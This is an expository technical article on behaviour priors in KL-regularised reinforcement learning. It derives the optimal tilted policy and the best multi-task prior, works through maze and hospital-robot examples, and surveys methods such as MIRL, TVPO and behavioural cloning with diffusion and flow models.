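# Learning an optimal behaviour prior for reinforcement learning agents

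## What a behaviour prior is

A behaviour prior is a probability distribution over an agent's possible actions in a given situation. It describes what a sensible agent would probably do without knowing the current task's reward, the numerical score that a reinforcement learning agent learns to increase by trial and error. Designers usually obtain the prior from recordings of people, or from tasks that other agents have already solved. They then train the agent to score well while keeping its behaviour close to the prior. Many papers call it a reference policy, a base policy or a default policy.

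An agent needs a prior because, with no knowledge, it starts by picking actions more or less at random, and in most environments nearly all random actions achieve nothing. *Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) described this problem for robot arms. An arm that earns a reward only when a bottle lands in a tray can move randomly above the table for a very long time without earning one, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. A person at the same table would pick up or stack objects without first relearning how to move an arm. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a distribution over arm movements on successful trials from other tasks, so that even a random draw from it tended to send the arm towards an object in view.

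### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each moment the agent and its surroundings are in some state. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that the agent usually does not know, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of the rewards with later ones discounted, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

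A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value function Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Unlike a system that learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, the agent produces its own data. A poor initial policy produces poor data, which makes learning much harder.

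A behaviour prior, π₀, has the same form as a policy, so an agent could act on it directly. In *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020) describe a good prior as general enough to contain the solutions to many tasks but narrow enough to make the search through them manageable.

Statisticians use "prior" for a belief about an unknown quantity, and some reinforcement learning research uses the word in the same way. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) surveys methods in which the designer specifies a distribution over something unknown, often the parameters that govern how the environment responds, and the agent updates it by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) describes a typical choice, the Dirichlet distribution,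 whose parameters act as counts of how often each transition has occurred. If a door has opened on eight of ten pushes, the counts record those results, and further pushes make the estimate more precise.

A behaviour prior contains no estimate of how often the door opens. It gives the probability that a sensible agent would push. No observation of the door can refute it, and the agent departs from it only where the reward makes departure worthwhile. (Some Bayesian methods do place their prior on the parameters of a policy, which brings the two ideas closer, but there too the distribution expresses doubt about which parameters are right, and data settle the doubt.)

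### The objective and its solution

KL-regularised reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise expected return minus a charge for departing from the prior:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − α · KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ)) ) ]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In a single state it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

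The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under the policy to its probability under the prior, averaged over the actions the policy takes. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The coefficient α, the prior strength, sets how much return the agent loses per nat. Language-model papers usually call this coefficient β.

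The best policy has a closed form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Fix one state and maximise Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − α Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), on condition that the probabilities sum to one. Attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the condition, differentiate with respect to π(a), and set the result to zero:

Q(a) − α( ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

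Rearranging gives ln π(a) = ln π₀(a) + Q(a)/α + a constant that is the same for every action. Exponentiating then gives

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/α) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave in π, so there is no other maximum. In words: start from the prior, multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its value, and rescale. Researchers often call this "tilting" the prior.

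When a task runs over many steps, Q has to include later KL penalties as well as later rewards. *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) defines the value of a state as V(s) = α ln Σₐ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. V is a softened maximum of Q, which approaches the best available Q as α shrinks and the average Q under the prior as α grows. An action therefore loses value if it leads to a state where the agent can collect its reward only by continuing to take actions that are unlikely under the prior.

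The solution has the shape of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the exponentiated value as the likelihood, and the literature on "RL as inference" builds on this resemblance. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows where the resemblance misleads. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1, a second gives either +2 or −2 but the agent does not know which, and many others give slightly less than 1. If the agent has more than a few rounds to play, it should try the uncertain action once and then act on what it learns. The exponential formula uses only that action's average reward, which is 0 if both cases are equally likely. With a hundred actions, a uniform prior and α = 1, the agent picks the uncertain action about once in 270 rounds, whereas choosing at random would pick it about once in 100. The tilted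 distribution therefore does not measure how likely each action is to be the best one, and an agent with a behaviour prior still has to work out what it has yet to learn.

### One decision worked through

An agent is at a junction in a maze. The prior, learned from earlier mazes, gives probability 0.70 to going forward, 0.25 to turning left and 0.05 to turning right. In this maze the rewards for these moves are 1, 2 and 4 respectively, and the episode ends after the move, so Q equals the reward. With α = 1 the three numerators are 0.70·e¹ = 1.90, 0.25·e² = 1.85 and 0.05·e⁴ = 2.73. Dividing each by their sum, 6.48, gives the policy. With α = 4 the exponents shrink to 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

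| | Forward | Left | Right | Expected reward | KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 1.40 | 0 |
| α = 4 | 0.621 | 0.285 | 0.094 | 1.57 | 0.02 |
| α = 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 2.55 | 0.68 |

Always turning right would earn the full 4, but it would depart from the prior by ln 20, or 3.00 nats. At α = 1 that leaves a net score of 1.00, compared with 1.40 for copying the prior and 1.87 for the optimal mixture.

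At α = 1, forward and left are almost equally likely, even though left has twice the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma that minus the KL divergence equals the entropy of the policy (a measure of how spread out it is) plus the average of ln π₀(a) over the policy's actions. The KL penalty therefore acts as a bonus for randomness plus a correction of ln π₀(a) to each action's reward. The corrected rewards are nearly equal, at 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 for forward and 2 − 1.39 = 0.61 for left.

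Under a uniform prior, the correction is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The agent then maximises return plus α times entropy, as in entropy-regularised or "maximum-entropy" reinforcement learning. In the maze, with α = 1, a uniform prior would give action probabilities of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The entropy bonus keeps a policy from settling on one action too early and is still widely used, for instance in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) accepted the case for randomness but questioned the uniform target, especially where the action space is large. For example, uniformly random actions make a simulated body with many joints twitch.

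Suppose the agents that supplied the prior never turned right, and the prior is 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Zero times any exponential is zero, so the policy never turns right either, however large the reward for doing so. The KL divergence is also infinite for any policy that gives weight to an action with prior probability zero, so the objective rules out such policies. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) states the general result that the optimal policy has exactly the same support as the prior, meaning that the two give positive probability to the same actions. Theorists often assume that this problem doesn't arise. For example, the analysis in *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, requires every action to have at least some minimum prior probability, which a prior fitted to real data isn't guaranteed to provide.

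The result also means that the optimal policy gives positive probability to every action that the prior does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* takes this as proof that a prior with full support prevents collapse onto a few actions. This guarantee is weak in practice, since at α = 0.1 the maze agent goes forward with a probability of only about one in a trillion.

### The direction of the charge

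KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π ‖ π₀) averages over the actions the policy takes, so an action the policy has given up contributes nothing to the sum. Dropping a habit therefore adds much less to the divergence than taking up something the prior almost never does. If the agent stops using some actions and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the divergence is −ln m, where m is the total prior probability of the actions it kept. This is 0.29 nats if the agent gives up left turns and 1.20 if it gives up forward moves, which make up most of the prior's behaviour. Always turning right gives 3.00, and would give 13.8 if right turns had a prior probability of one in a million.

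Swapping the arguments changes which deviations are penalised. KL(π₀ ‖ π) averages over the prior's actions, so the penalty is infinite if the agent drops any of them, but only about 0.11 nats if it moves a tenth of its probability to an action that has zero probability under the prior. This penalty therefore forces the agent to keep all the prior's actions but leaves it fairly free to add new ones, including dangerous ones.

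Language-model researchers call the policy-first order "reverse" KL and the other "forward" KL. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning the model can concentrate on one cluster of likely behaviour and ignore the others. This tendency is strongest in policies too simple to represent several clusters, since the exact solution above keeps them all. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two orders while training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematical reasoning. Reverse KL gave better results, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than is useful for mathematics. This is weak evidence for a general preference because it covers only one small model and one kind of task. At least where safety matters, the stronger reason for using reverse KL, the usual order, is that it penalises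 unfamiliar behaviour heavily.

### What a prior is for

Early in training, the agent's Q estimates are roughly equal because it hasn't yet learned which actions are better. Equal values cancel out of the closed form and leave π = π₀, so an agent that follows the formula explores by sampling actions from the prior, which keeps the arm from flailing.

The penalty for deviating from the prior still applies after exploration, so the prior also shapes the final behaviour. If two actions have equal value, the trained policy chooses them in the same proportion as the prior does. A designer can therefore encourage smooth movement through the prior, without writing a reward for it. Tirumala and colleagues contrast this with algorithms that keep resetting π₀ to a recent copy of the policy, which limit the size of each update but do not necessarily constrain the final policy.

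A prior can also carry knowledge from one task to another. In an example from Galashov and colleagues, a simulated humanoid must walk to reach any destination, so a prior that captures walking remains useful when the destination changes. Priors can come from sources other than a robot's past. *SkillShift-Bench* interprets its prior as something a large language model, human knowledge or a stored workflow could supply.

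These uses can conflict. A prior strong enough to keep an agent from acting at random may also keep its final policy from earning as much reward as the task allows, as in the α = 4 row of the table, where the agent earns 1.57 out of a possible 4. Faster learning under a KL penalty doesn't guarantee a high task reward either. Hao and colleagues proved that, when an agent learns from a fixed dataset in a problem small enough to tabulate, the data it needs to come within ε of the optimum grow roughly as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the usual guarantee without a KL penalty. Halving the error then takes about twice the data instead of four times. The optimum in their result is the best score after subtracting the KL penalty, and the α = 4 policy is optimal by that measure despite its low reward.

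### Where the idea came from

The mathematics began in control theory, where the reference was the motion of a system left to itself and did not have to be learned. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (Kappen, 2005) showed how to solve a class of noisy control problems by averaging over random trajectories. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) let the agent choose the probabilities of the next state directly, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the "passive dynamics", usually a random walk. This made the equation for the value of each state linear and much easier to solve. In Todorov's simplest example, heads carries a penalty of 1, tails carries none, and the passive dynamics are a fair coin. The optimal probability of heads is 0.27, because forcing tails every time would add more to the divergence penalty than it would remove from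 the penalty for heads. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) named the family KL control and showed that the 2005 method was a special case. Later work in reinforcement learning mostly kept a hand-picked reference, typically the uniform one, until *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) used a learned one. It trained agents on several tasks at once, fitted one shared policy to the behaviour of all of them, and kept each agent close to that policy as it continued to learn. Galashov and colleagues then hid information about the goal from the shared policy so that it could learn only general habits, and in 2020 Tirumala and colleagues gathered such methods into a single framework under the name "behavior priors".

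## What makes a prior optimal

A prior is optimal only relative to a criterion, and researchers use at least four. Those who train agents on many tasks usually look for the prior with the smallest average divergence from the policies that solve the tasks, because it minimizes the KL penalty. Others judge a prior by how fast an agent that starts from it learns something new. Posterior behavioural cloning, a way of fitting priors to demonstrations, aims for this. A system that has to predict people or work with them needs a prior that matches what people do, and the method called "Optimal Behavior Prior" serves that purpose. For safety, the criterion may be that the prior gives no probability to anything a trusted demonstrator would never do, as in pessimistic imitation.

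An example shows how these criteria conflict. A delivery robot in a hospital can take a main corridor, a side corridor or a shortcut through a restricted ward. The main corridor is best for 90% of deliveries and the ward for the other 10%. Staff on the same errands take the main corridor 60% of the time, the side corridor 35% and the ward 5%, but the most trusted porter never enters the ward. In the table, "average divergence" is the KL divergence between a policy that always takes the best route and the prior. "Average tries" is the number of times the robot must draw a route from the prior before it draws the best one. Both are averages over deliveries.

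| Criterion | Main | Side | Ward | Average divergence (nats) | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least average divergence | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Fastest search | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| Closest match to staff | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 3.5 |
| Exclusion of the ward | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The prior with the least divergence gives each route a probability equal to how often that route is best. Searching with this prior takes 2.0 tries on average, the same as tossing a fair coin between the main corridor and the ward, because the robot needs an average of ten tries for each ward delivery. Search is fastest when the probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the frequencies, which here gives odds of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. A prior that matches the staff's behaviour puts a third of its probability on a side corridor that is never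 the best route.

Many priors exclude the ward. The one in the table is the staff's prior with the ward removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. With that prior, the robot can never learn the best route for one in ten deliveries. It therefore fails on both numerical measures, but it is what the hospital wants if the ward holds infectious patients.

### The prior with the least average divergence

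Suppose an agent faces task w with probability p(w), and the tasks share an environment but have different rewards. Each task has its own policy π_w, which for now stays fixed. All of them share one prior π₀, which has access to the history x of states and actions so far but not to the identity of the task. The best prior minimises

Σ_w p(w) · E[ KL(π_w(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x)) ],

where the expectation runs over the histories that π_w produces. For fixed policies the rewards are fixed too, so this prior also maximises the KL-regularised objective.

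The solution takes a few steps. Pick one history x. Task w contributes to the sum at x in proportion to p(w) times the probability that π_w would have produced x, and by Bayes' rule these weights, once rescaled, are p(w|x), the probability of the task given the history. Next, split each divergence into Σₐ π_w(a) ln π_w(a) − Σₐ π_w(a) ln π₀(a). Only the second part depends on the prior. Averaged over tasks, it is −Σₐ m(a) ln π₀(a), where

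m(a|x) = Σ_w p(w|x) · π_w(a|x)

is the mixture of the task policies. Adding Σₐ m(a) ln m(a), which the choice of prior cannot affect, turns this expression into KL(m ‖ π₀). That is zero when π₀ = m and positive otherwise, so the mixture is the best prior.

The same steps give the price of using any other prior:

average KL(π_w ‖ π₀) = average KL(π_w ‖ m) + KL(m ‖ π₀).

If two equally likely tasks have policies (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) over three actions, the best prior before the agent has acted is their average, (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). The first policy diverges from this prior by 0.53 nats and the second by 0.39, for an average of 0.46. With a uniform prior, the average is 0.62. The extra 0.16 is the best prior's divergence from the uniform one.

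The history then changes the weights. If the agent meets the same choice twice and initially takes the first action, task one becomes 90% likely, because its policy takes that action nine times as often as the other policy. The best prior at the second choice is therefore 0.9 × (0.9, 0.1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) = (0.82, 0.10, 0.08).

Tirumala and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to picking a task at random and then running its expert. An agent that acts on this prior therefore tends to stick with one task's behaviour. In the example, it takes the first action and then the third 4% of the time (0.5 × 0.08). A prior without memory would use the action probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) at both choices and produce that sequence 20% of the time, even though it is rare under one expert and impossible under the other.

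Computing p(w|x) exactly is infeasible in large problems, so Tirumala and colleagues sample behaviour from the task policies and train a network to predict the actions, which approximates the same mixture.

### The minimum cost is a mutual information

The average divergence from the mixture equals the mutual information between the task and the action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the task policies. In the two-task example, the mixture has an entropy of 0.94 nats and the policies average 0.48, which gives the 0.46 nats found above. Someone who didn't know the task would learn 0.46 nats about it on average from seeing one action, out of the ln 2 = 0.69 nats needed to identify it for certain.

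Under the best prior, the KL penalty measures how much behaviour differs between tasks. Both policies take the second action 10% of the time, and this shared behaviour adds nothing to the penalty. A complicated movement that every task requires also adds nothing, although it would add a lot under a uniform prior.

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) applies the identity to states instead of tasks. If the prior is a single distribution over actions that can't depend on the state, the best prior is the agent's overall action frequency, and the minimum penalty is the mutual information between state and action. This is equivalent to a problem in communications engineering, where a signal must be sent accurately through a channel of limited capacity. The agent's channel runs from what it observes to what it does, and every distinction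 between states that affects its actions adds to the penalty. The agent should therefore ignore distinctions that bring little reward.

### Improving the policies and the prior together

The derivation held the policies fixed, but the policies also depend on the prior. Each task's best policy for a given prior is the tilted one from the previous section, and the best prior for a given set of policies is their mixture. Tirumala and colleagues point out that both can be improved by alternating these two updates. *Distral*, the joint training algorithm of Teh and colleagues, approximates this procedure with neural networks.

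The optimal prior for a set of tasks depends on the prior strength α. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, each lasting a single move. One action gives a reward of 2 in task one and nothing in task two, another does the reverse, and a compromise gives 1.5 in both. Starting from a uniform prior with α = 1, each round of updates multiplies the odds of the compromise by about 1.07. After about 80 rounds the prior gives it more than 99%, and the agent takes it in both tasks. The optimal prior therefore excludes the best action for each task. With α = 0.5, the odds of the compromise shrink each round instead. The prior approaches an even split between the other two actions, and each task's policy takes the better one 98% of the time.

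Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, analysed alternating updates of the policy and a prior that ignores the state. If the value estimates and the weighting of the states stay fixed, and the first policy gives every action some probability, the updates converge to an optimal pair, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. During real training, the value estimates also change. The usual proofs update each state independently, so they do not apply to a prior that averages the policy over all states. Leibfried and Grau-Moya did not prove that the full procedure converges, though earlier grid-world experiments had converged.

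### Why the prior must know less than the policy

If the prior is given all the information the policy has, including the task, p(w|x) is 1 for the current task and 0 for the rest. The mixture then contains only the current task's policy, so the best prior is an exact copy of that policy and the penalty is zero.

Alternating the updates in this case gradually removes the original prior's influence. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(Q/α), so k rounds multiply the original prior by exp(kQ/α), as if α were k times smaller. At the maze junction of the previous section, with α = 1, the probability of turning right rises from 0.05 to 0.42 after one round, 0.89 after two and 0.99 after three. The agent soon takes the highest-valued action almost every time, and the learned prior contains only the solution to that maze.

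A useful prior therefore needs some limit on its information or its complexity. For example, Galashov and colleagues hid the goal from the prior. The penalty then also encourages the policy to act similarly in situations that differ only in the hidden inputs. To hide the right inputs, the designer must know in advance which ones matter.

In *Minimum Description Length Control*, Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2023) penalised the complexity of the prior's network during training, so that the prior kept an input only if it helped to predict the policy's actions across tasks. In a grid of four connected rooms with changing goals, the prior learned to ignore the goal and the last reward but kept the agent's position and previous direction, which usually indicate the nearest door. When the goals moved to rooms that the agent had not trained on, the agent adapted faster than one with an unrestricted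 prior.

In their experiments with a simulated cart and pole, copying the policy from one task could prevent an agent from learning the next. The agents trained on a series of tasks that involved either balancing an upright pole or swinging it up from below. When a balancing task came just before a swing-up task with sparse rewards, the agent with the unrestricted prior never learned to swing the pole up, because the prior had essentially copied the balancing policy. The same agent did well when the preceding task was another swing-up.

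### Learning an action prior during training

Grau-Moya and colleagues turned the mutual-information result into a learning algorithm, MIRL. Its baseline, soft Q-learning, trains value estimates with a softened maximum over actions and an implicit uniform prior. MIRL instead uses a learned prior in the softened maximum, and this prior is the same in every state. After each move, MIRL shifts the prior slightly towards the current policy's action probabilities, so the prior becomes a running average of the agent's behaviour. When the agent explores, it samples actions from the prior instead of uniformly.

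The algorithm also lowers the prior strength as the error in the value estimates falls. Early on, when the estimates are poor, the agent stays close to its usual actions. Later the penalty for departing from those actions fades and MIRL approaches ordinary Q-learning, so the prior mainly affects how fast the agent learns and leaves the final policy largely unconstrained.

MIRL learned to go right sooner than soft Q-learning in a long corridor with the goal at the right-hand end. Grau-Moya and colleagues then compared it with soft Q-learning and a deep Q-network, which has no regularisation, on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each. They scaled each game's scores so that random play was 0% and a human player's score was 100%. MIRL's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and about 50% higher than the deep Q-network's. MIRL reached soft Q-learning's final level in about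 half the steps.

MIRL's gains varied between games. Comparing the best saved version of each method, MIRL led in 11 games, soft Q-learning in 5 and the deep Q-network in 3. The mean score rose only from 389% to 413%, and in *Alien* MIRL scored 40% against the deep Q-network's 102%. In eight games, the researchers also tested soft Q-learning with the learned prior used only for exploration. This helped only slightly, so most of MIRL's advantage seems to have come from using the prior in the value estimates.

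A prior with no access to the state is crude because it can record only that some actions are more useful than others. Grau-Moya and colleagues also note that if an action is essential once but usually brings a heavy penalty, the prior may make it so rare that the agent never discovers its use. They suggest mixing in some uniform exploration, much as the fastest-search prior for the hospital robot gives the ward more than its share.

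The baselines were modest even for 2019, when the researchers named Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning, as the state of the art. Later that year Leibfried and Grau-Moya extended the idea to simulated robots with continuous movements. Their version was competitive with other methods of the time and beat soft actor-critic, a leading entropy-regularised algorithm, on a four-legged robot called Ant.

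### When a learned prior provably helps

A learned prior can mislead as well as help, and Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*, looked for the dividing line. They studied problems with finitely many states and actions, exact gradients and the penalty KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is the reverse of the usual order. Let n be the number of actions and q the probability that the prior gives to the best one. Their upper bound on the lost return is proportional to

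κ = 2nq / (2nq − 1), averaged over states.

A uniform prior has q = 1/n, which makes κ equal to 2, so a learned prior improves the bound wherever it gives the best action a higher probability than 1/n. A bad prior can worsen the bound far more than a good one can improve it. With four actions, raising q from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers κ from 2 to 1.33, and a perfect prior lowers it to 1.14. Lowering q to 0.15 raises κ to 6, and at 0.125 or below the formula gives no guarantee.

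The bound on the number of training steps grows with the square of the average κ. Even a perfect prior cuts this bound by less than a factor of four, and Moskovitz and colleagues call the gains relatively small. If the policy also starts from the prior, a second bound is proportional to the average of 1 − q, which can be much smaller when the prior is nearly right. Both results compare worst-case bounds, so they do not predict how many steps a particular agent will need.

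When an agent faces many tasks, the paper recommends the prior with the smallest average total variation distance from the optimal policies. If each task has a single best action, that distance is 1 − q, where q is the probability the prior gives to that action. The average distance falls in proportion to the probability moved to the most common best action, so the optimal prior puts all its probability there. Under this prior, the hospital robot would always take the main corridor, which differs from all four answers in the table.

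The average distance in that case is only 0.1, well below the 0.67 of a uniform prior over three routes. Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that a prior with a below-uniform average distance speeds up learning in expectation. But q is 0 for ward deliveries, so their guarantee does not hold for those tasks. They also claim in an appendix that the same all-or-nothing prior minimises the average KL divergence. This cannot be right when the optimal action differs between tasks, because a policy that chooses the ward has infinite divergence from a prior that never does, whereas the average divergence from the mixture is 0.33 nats. The concentrated prior is optimal only for total variation, and under the usual order of the KL penalty it would prevent the agent from ever choosing the ward.

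Their algorithm, TVPO, starts with a nearly uniform prior and concentrates it as the agent completes more tasks. They tested it on a small branching maze in which every task required the same early turns and only the last few varied. Over 20 runs of five tasks each, TVPO solved the tasks more consistently than methods that fitted the prior by KL divergence. Those methods updated the prior from the beginning of each task, when the policy was still poor, so they learned the shared turns more slowly. Because the mixture formula depends on the quality of the policies in it, which are mostly noise early in training, delaying the updates until the policy had improved raised the reward.

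In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues added a guarantee about learning the prior itself. If tasks are drawn independently from one distribution, and the prior always gives the best action at least some minimum probability, the average regret of their complexity-penalised prior tends to zero as the number of tasks grows. Regret is how much worse the prior fits the optimal policies than the best fixed prior in hindsight. They combined this result with the 2021 bound to argue that later tasks need fewer training steps. But zero regret only means that the agent has found the best single prior for its tasks. If the optimal policies rarely agree, even that prior may be little better than a uniform one.

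## Fitting a prior to demonstrations

The mixture formula in the previous section assumes that the designer has a policy for each task. Often the designer has only recordings without rewards, such as a few dozen trials in which a person steered a robot arm. To turn recordings into a prior, the designer chooses whom to record and in which situations, chooses a type of model, fits it by behavioural cloning (supervised learning that predicts the demonstrator's action from the situation), and tests it before reinforcement learning.

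Two faults often remain after this procedure. The prior may give no probability to actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes, and it may predict a single action with near certainty in situations the demonstrations never reached. A robot that only imitates can sometimes work adequately with either fault, but either can stop it from improving later.

### Choosing the demonstrations

The number of demonstrations a prior needs depends heavily on the length of the task. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) starts from a bound that Rajaraman et al. proved in 2020 for problems with finitely many states. With T demonstrations of a task that has S states and lasts H steps, the cloned policy's expected return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about H²S·log(T)/T. No method that uses only the demonstrations can do much better in the worst case. H is squared because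 the agent can make a mistake at any of the H steps, and a mistake may take it to a state that no demonstration covers, where it can lose the reward of every remaining step. A task twice as long may therefore need about four times as many demonstrations.

The bound holds even if the demonstrator is inconsistent or makes mistakes, but it only guarantees matching that demonstrator. Inconsistency also lowers some models' performance more than others'. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) studied a simulated task in which a robot hangs a tool on a frame, using demonstrations from humans who paused for varying lengths just before the insertion. A model that predicted a single action succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 78% for one that represented a whole distribution of actions. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 8 when the demonstrations came instead from a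 trained policy that always acts the same way in the same state.

Recordings from a single consistent expert show one way of doing the task and few mistakes, so they give the prior little information about other methods or how to recover from mistakes. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, recommend datasets that cover a broad range of situations and contain enough recordings near each one. On a fixed budget, adding situations leaves fewer recordings for each.

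### Choosing a model

In a small problem, the model can be a table of how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. Robots have continuous actions and are rarely in the same state twice, so their designers train a neural network instead. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard choice is to model the actions with a Gaussian distribution that has a separate mean and standard deviation for each action dimension. Generating an action takes one pass through the network, and a short formula gives the exact probability density of any action.

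A single Gaussian has one peak, so it averages two distinct ways of acting. Suppose a robot approaches a post. Half the demonstrators steer left, at about −1, and half steer right, at about +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its most probable action is to drive straight into the post, and it puts 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where demonstrators practically never steer. A KL penalty against this prior would be about 0.5 nats lower for driving straight than for steering to either side.

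A mixture of several Gaussians can represent left and right as separate modes and still gives exact densities in one pass. But the designer has to choose the number of components, and the KL divergence between mixtures has no simple formula, so training has to estimate it from samples.

Diffusion models don't require the designer to fix the number of peaks. During training, the designer adds random noise to a demonstrated action and the network learns to predict that noise. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps. Flow matching is a similar method. It draws a noise value z and a time t between 0 and 1, forms the point ta + (1 − t)z on the line from the noise to the demonstrated action a, and trains the network to predict the direction a − z. To act, the robot starts from noise and follows the predicted directions. Different starting values may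 lead the robot left or right round the post. *MARS Policy* (2026) attributes flow matching's ability to represent several ways of acting to this random start.

Diffusion and flow priors are slower and harder to use in a KL penalty. Diffusion policies often need 5 to 100 network evaluations per action, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) notes that neither type gives an action's exact likelihood without heavy computation. The KL penalty contains ln π₀(a), so a designer using either type has to approximate that term or keep the agent near the prior in some other way.

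Pan and colleagues questioned whether robots need this flexibility. They trained the same networks as flow models and as regression models, which predict one action by least squares, and compared them on 28 benchmarks. The flow version was more than 5% better on only a handful, mostly tasks that need great precision. On artificial data with two different actions in the same state, regression predicted an action between the two, but such distinct alternatives hardly appeared on the benchmarks. When they replaced each sampled action with the average of 64 samples, success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block and from 80% to 76% at hanging the tool. They suggest that observations have so many dimensions, and demonstrations are so few, that two recordings rarely show conflicting actions in nearly the same situation. *Physical AI* (2026) cites a similar tie between regression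 and diffusion on Libero, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks.

These comparisons measure how well a policy performs when a robot uses it unchanged. A regression model returns only one action per situation, so even if its success rate is high, later training has no alternatives to choose from. A prior must therefore be a distribution over actions, even where the benchmark score doesn't depend on having one.

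### Fitting the model and deciding when to stop

Behavioural cloning picks the model π₀ that maximises the sum of ln π₀(a|s) over the recorded pairs of situation and action. (Diffusion and flow models minimise their prediction error instead.) With unlimited data, maximising this sum is equivalent to minimising KL(π_D ‖ π₀), where π_D is the demonstrator's policy, so the prior can't give zero probability to any action the demonstrator takes. But a finite dataset may omit actions the demonstrator takes only occasionally. The model can give these zero probability without lowering the sum, which leaves more probability for the recorded actions.

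Longer training can make this worse. Sun and colleagues tracked it with pass@k. They run a policy k times from each starting position, count the position as solved if at least one run succeeds, and average over positions. If each run from a position succeeds with probability q, that position contributes 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ to the average. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time from one position and 20% from another. Its pass@1, which is its average success rate, is 50%, and its pass@10 is 95%. If more training changes the two success rates to 100% and 2%, pass@1 rises to 51% while pass@10 falls to 59%.

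Sun and colleagues found this pattern in diffusion policies trained on 200 demonstrations per task, and in a much larger model trained on 65 simulated kitchen tasks with 100 demonstrations each. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k. They linked the decline to overfitting. In one test, they trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations of the same task and compared their predictions on 600 other demonstrations. The predictions grew more similar at first, then diverged as each policy increasingly fitted its own set.

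### Actions missing from the prior

Wagenmaker and colleagues give a precise definition of coverage. A prior covers the demonstrator with parameter c if, in every state and for every action,

π₀(a|s) ≥ c · π_D(a|s).

An agent sampling from such a prior needs at most 1/c times as many draws as the demonstrator to draw any given action the demonstrator takes. If c is zero, at least one of the demonstrator's actions never appears.

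Small datasets make this likely. If a demonstrator takes an action on average once in 50 visits to a state, there is a two-in-three chance that 20 recorded visits will not include it. A prior built from the counts then gives the action zero probability, and as the first section showed, no reward can raise that under the KL-regularised solution.

The problem also arises without a KL penalty. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct two small environments in which, with too few demonstrations, at least half of all possible datasets leave out an essential action. Every policy limited to the cloned policy's actions then does worse than the demonstrator. More practice doesn't help if the agent collects its experience by running the cloned policy, because it never tries the missing action and so can't learn whether that action is better.

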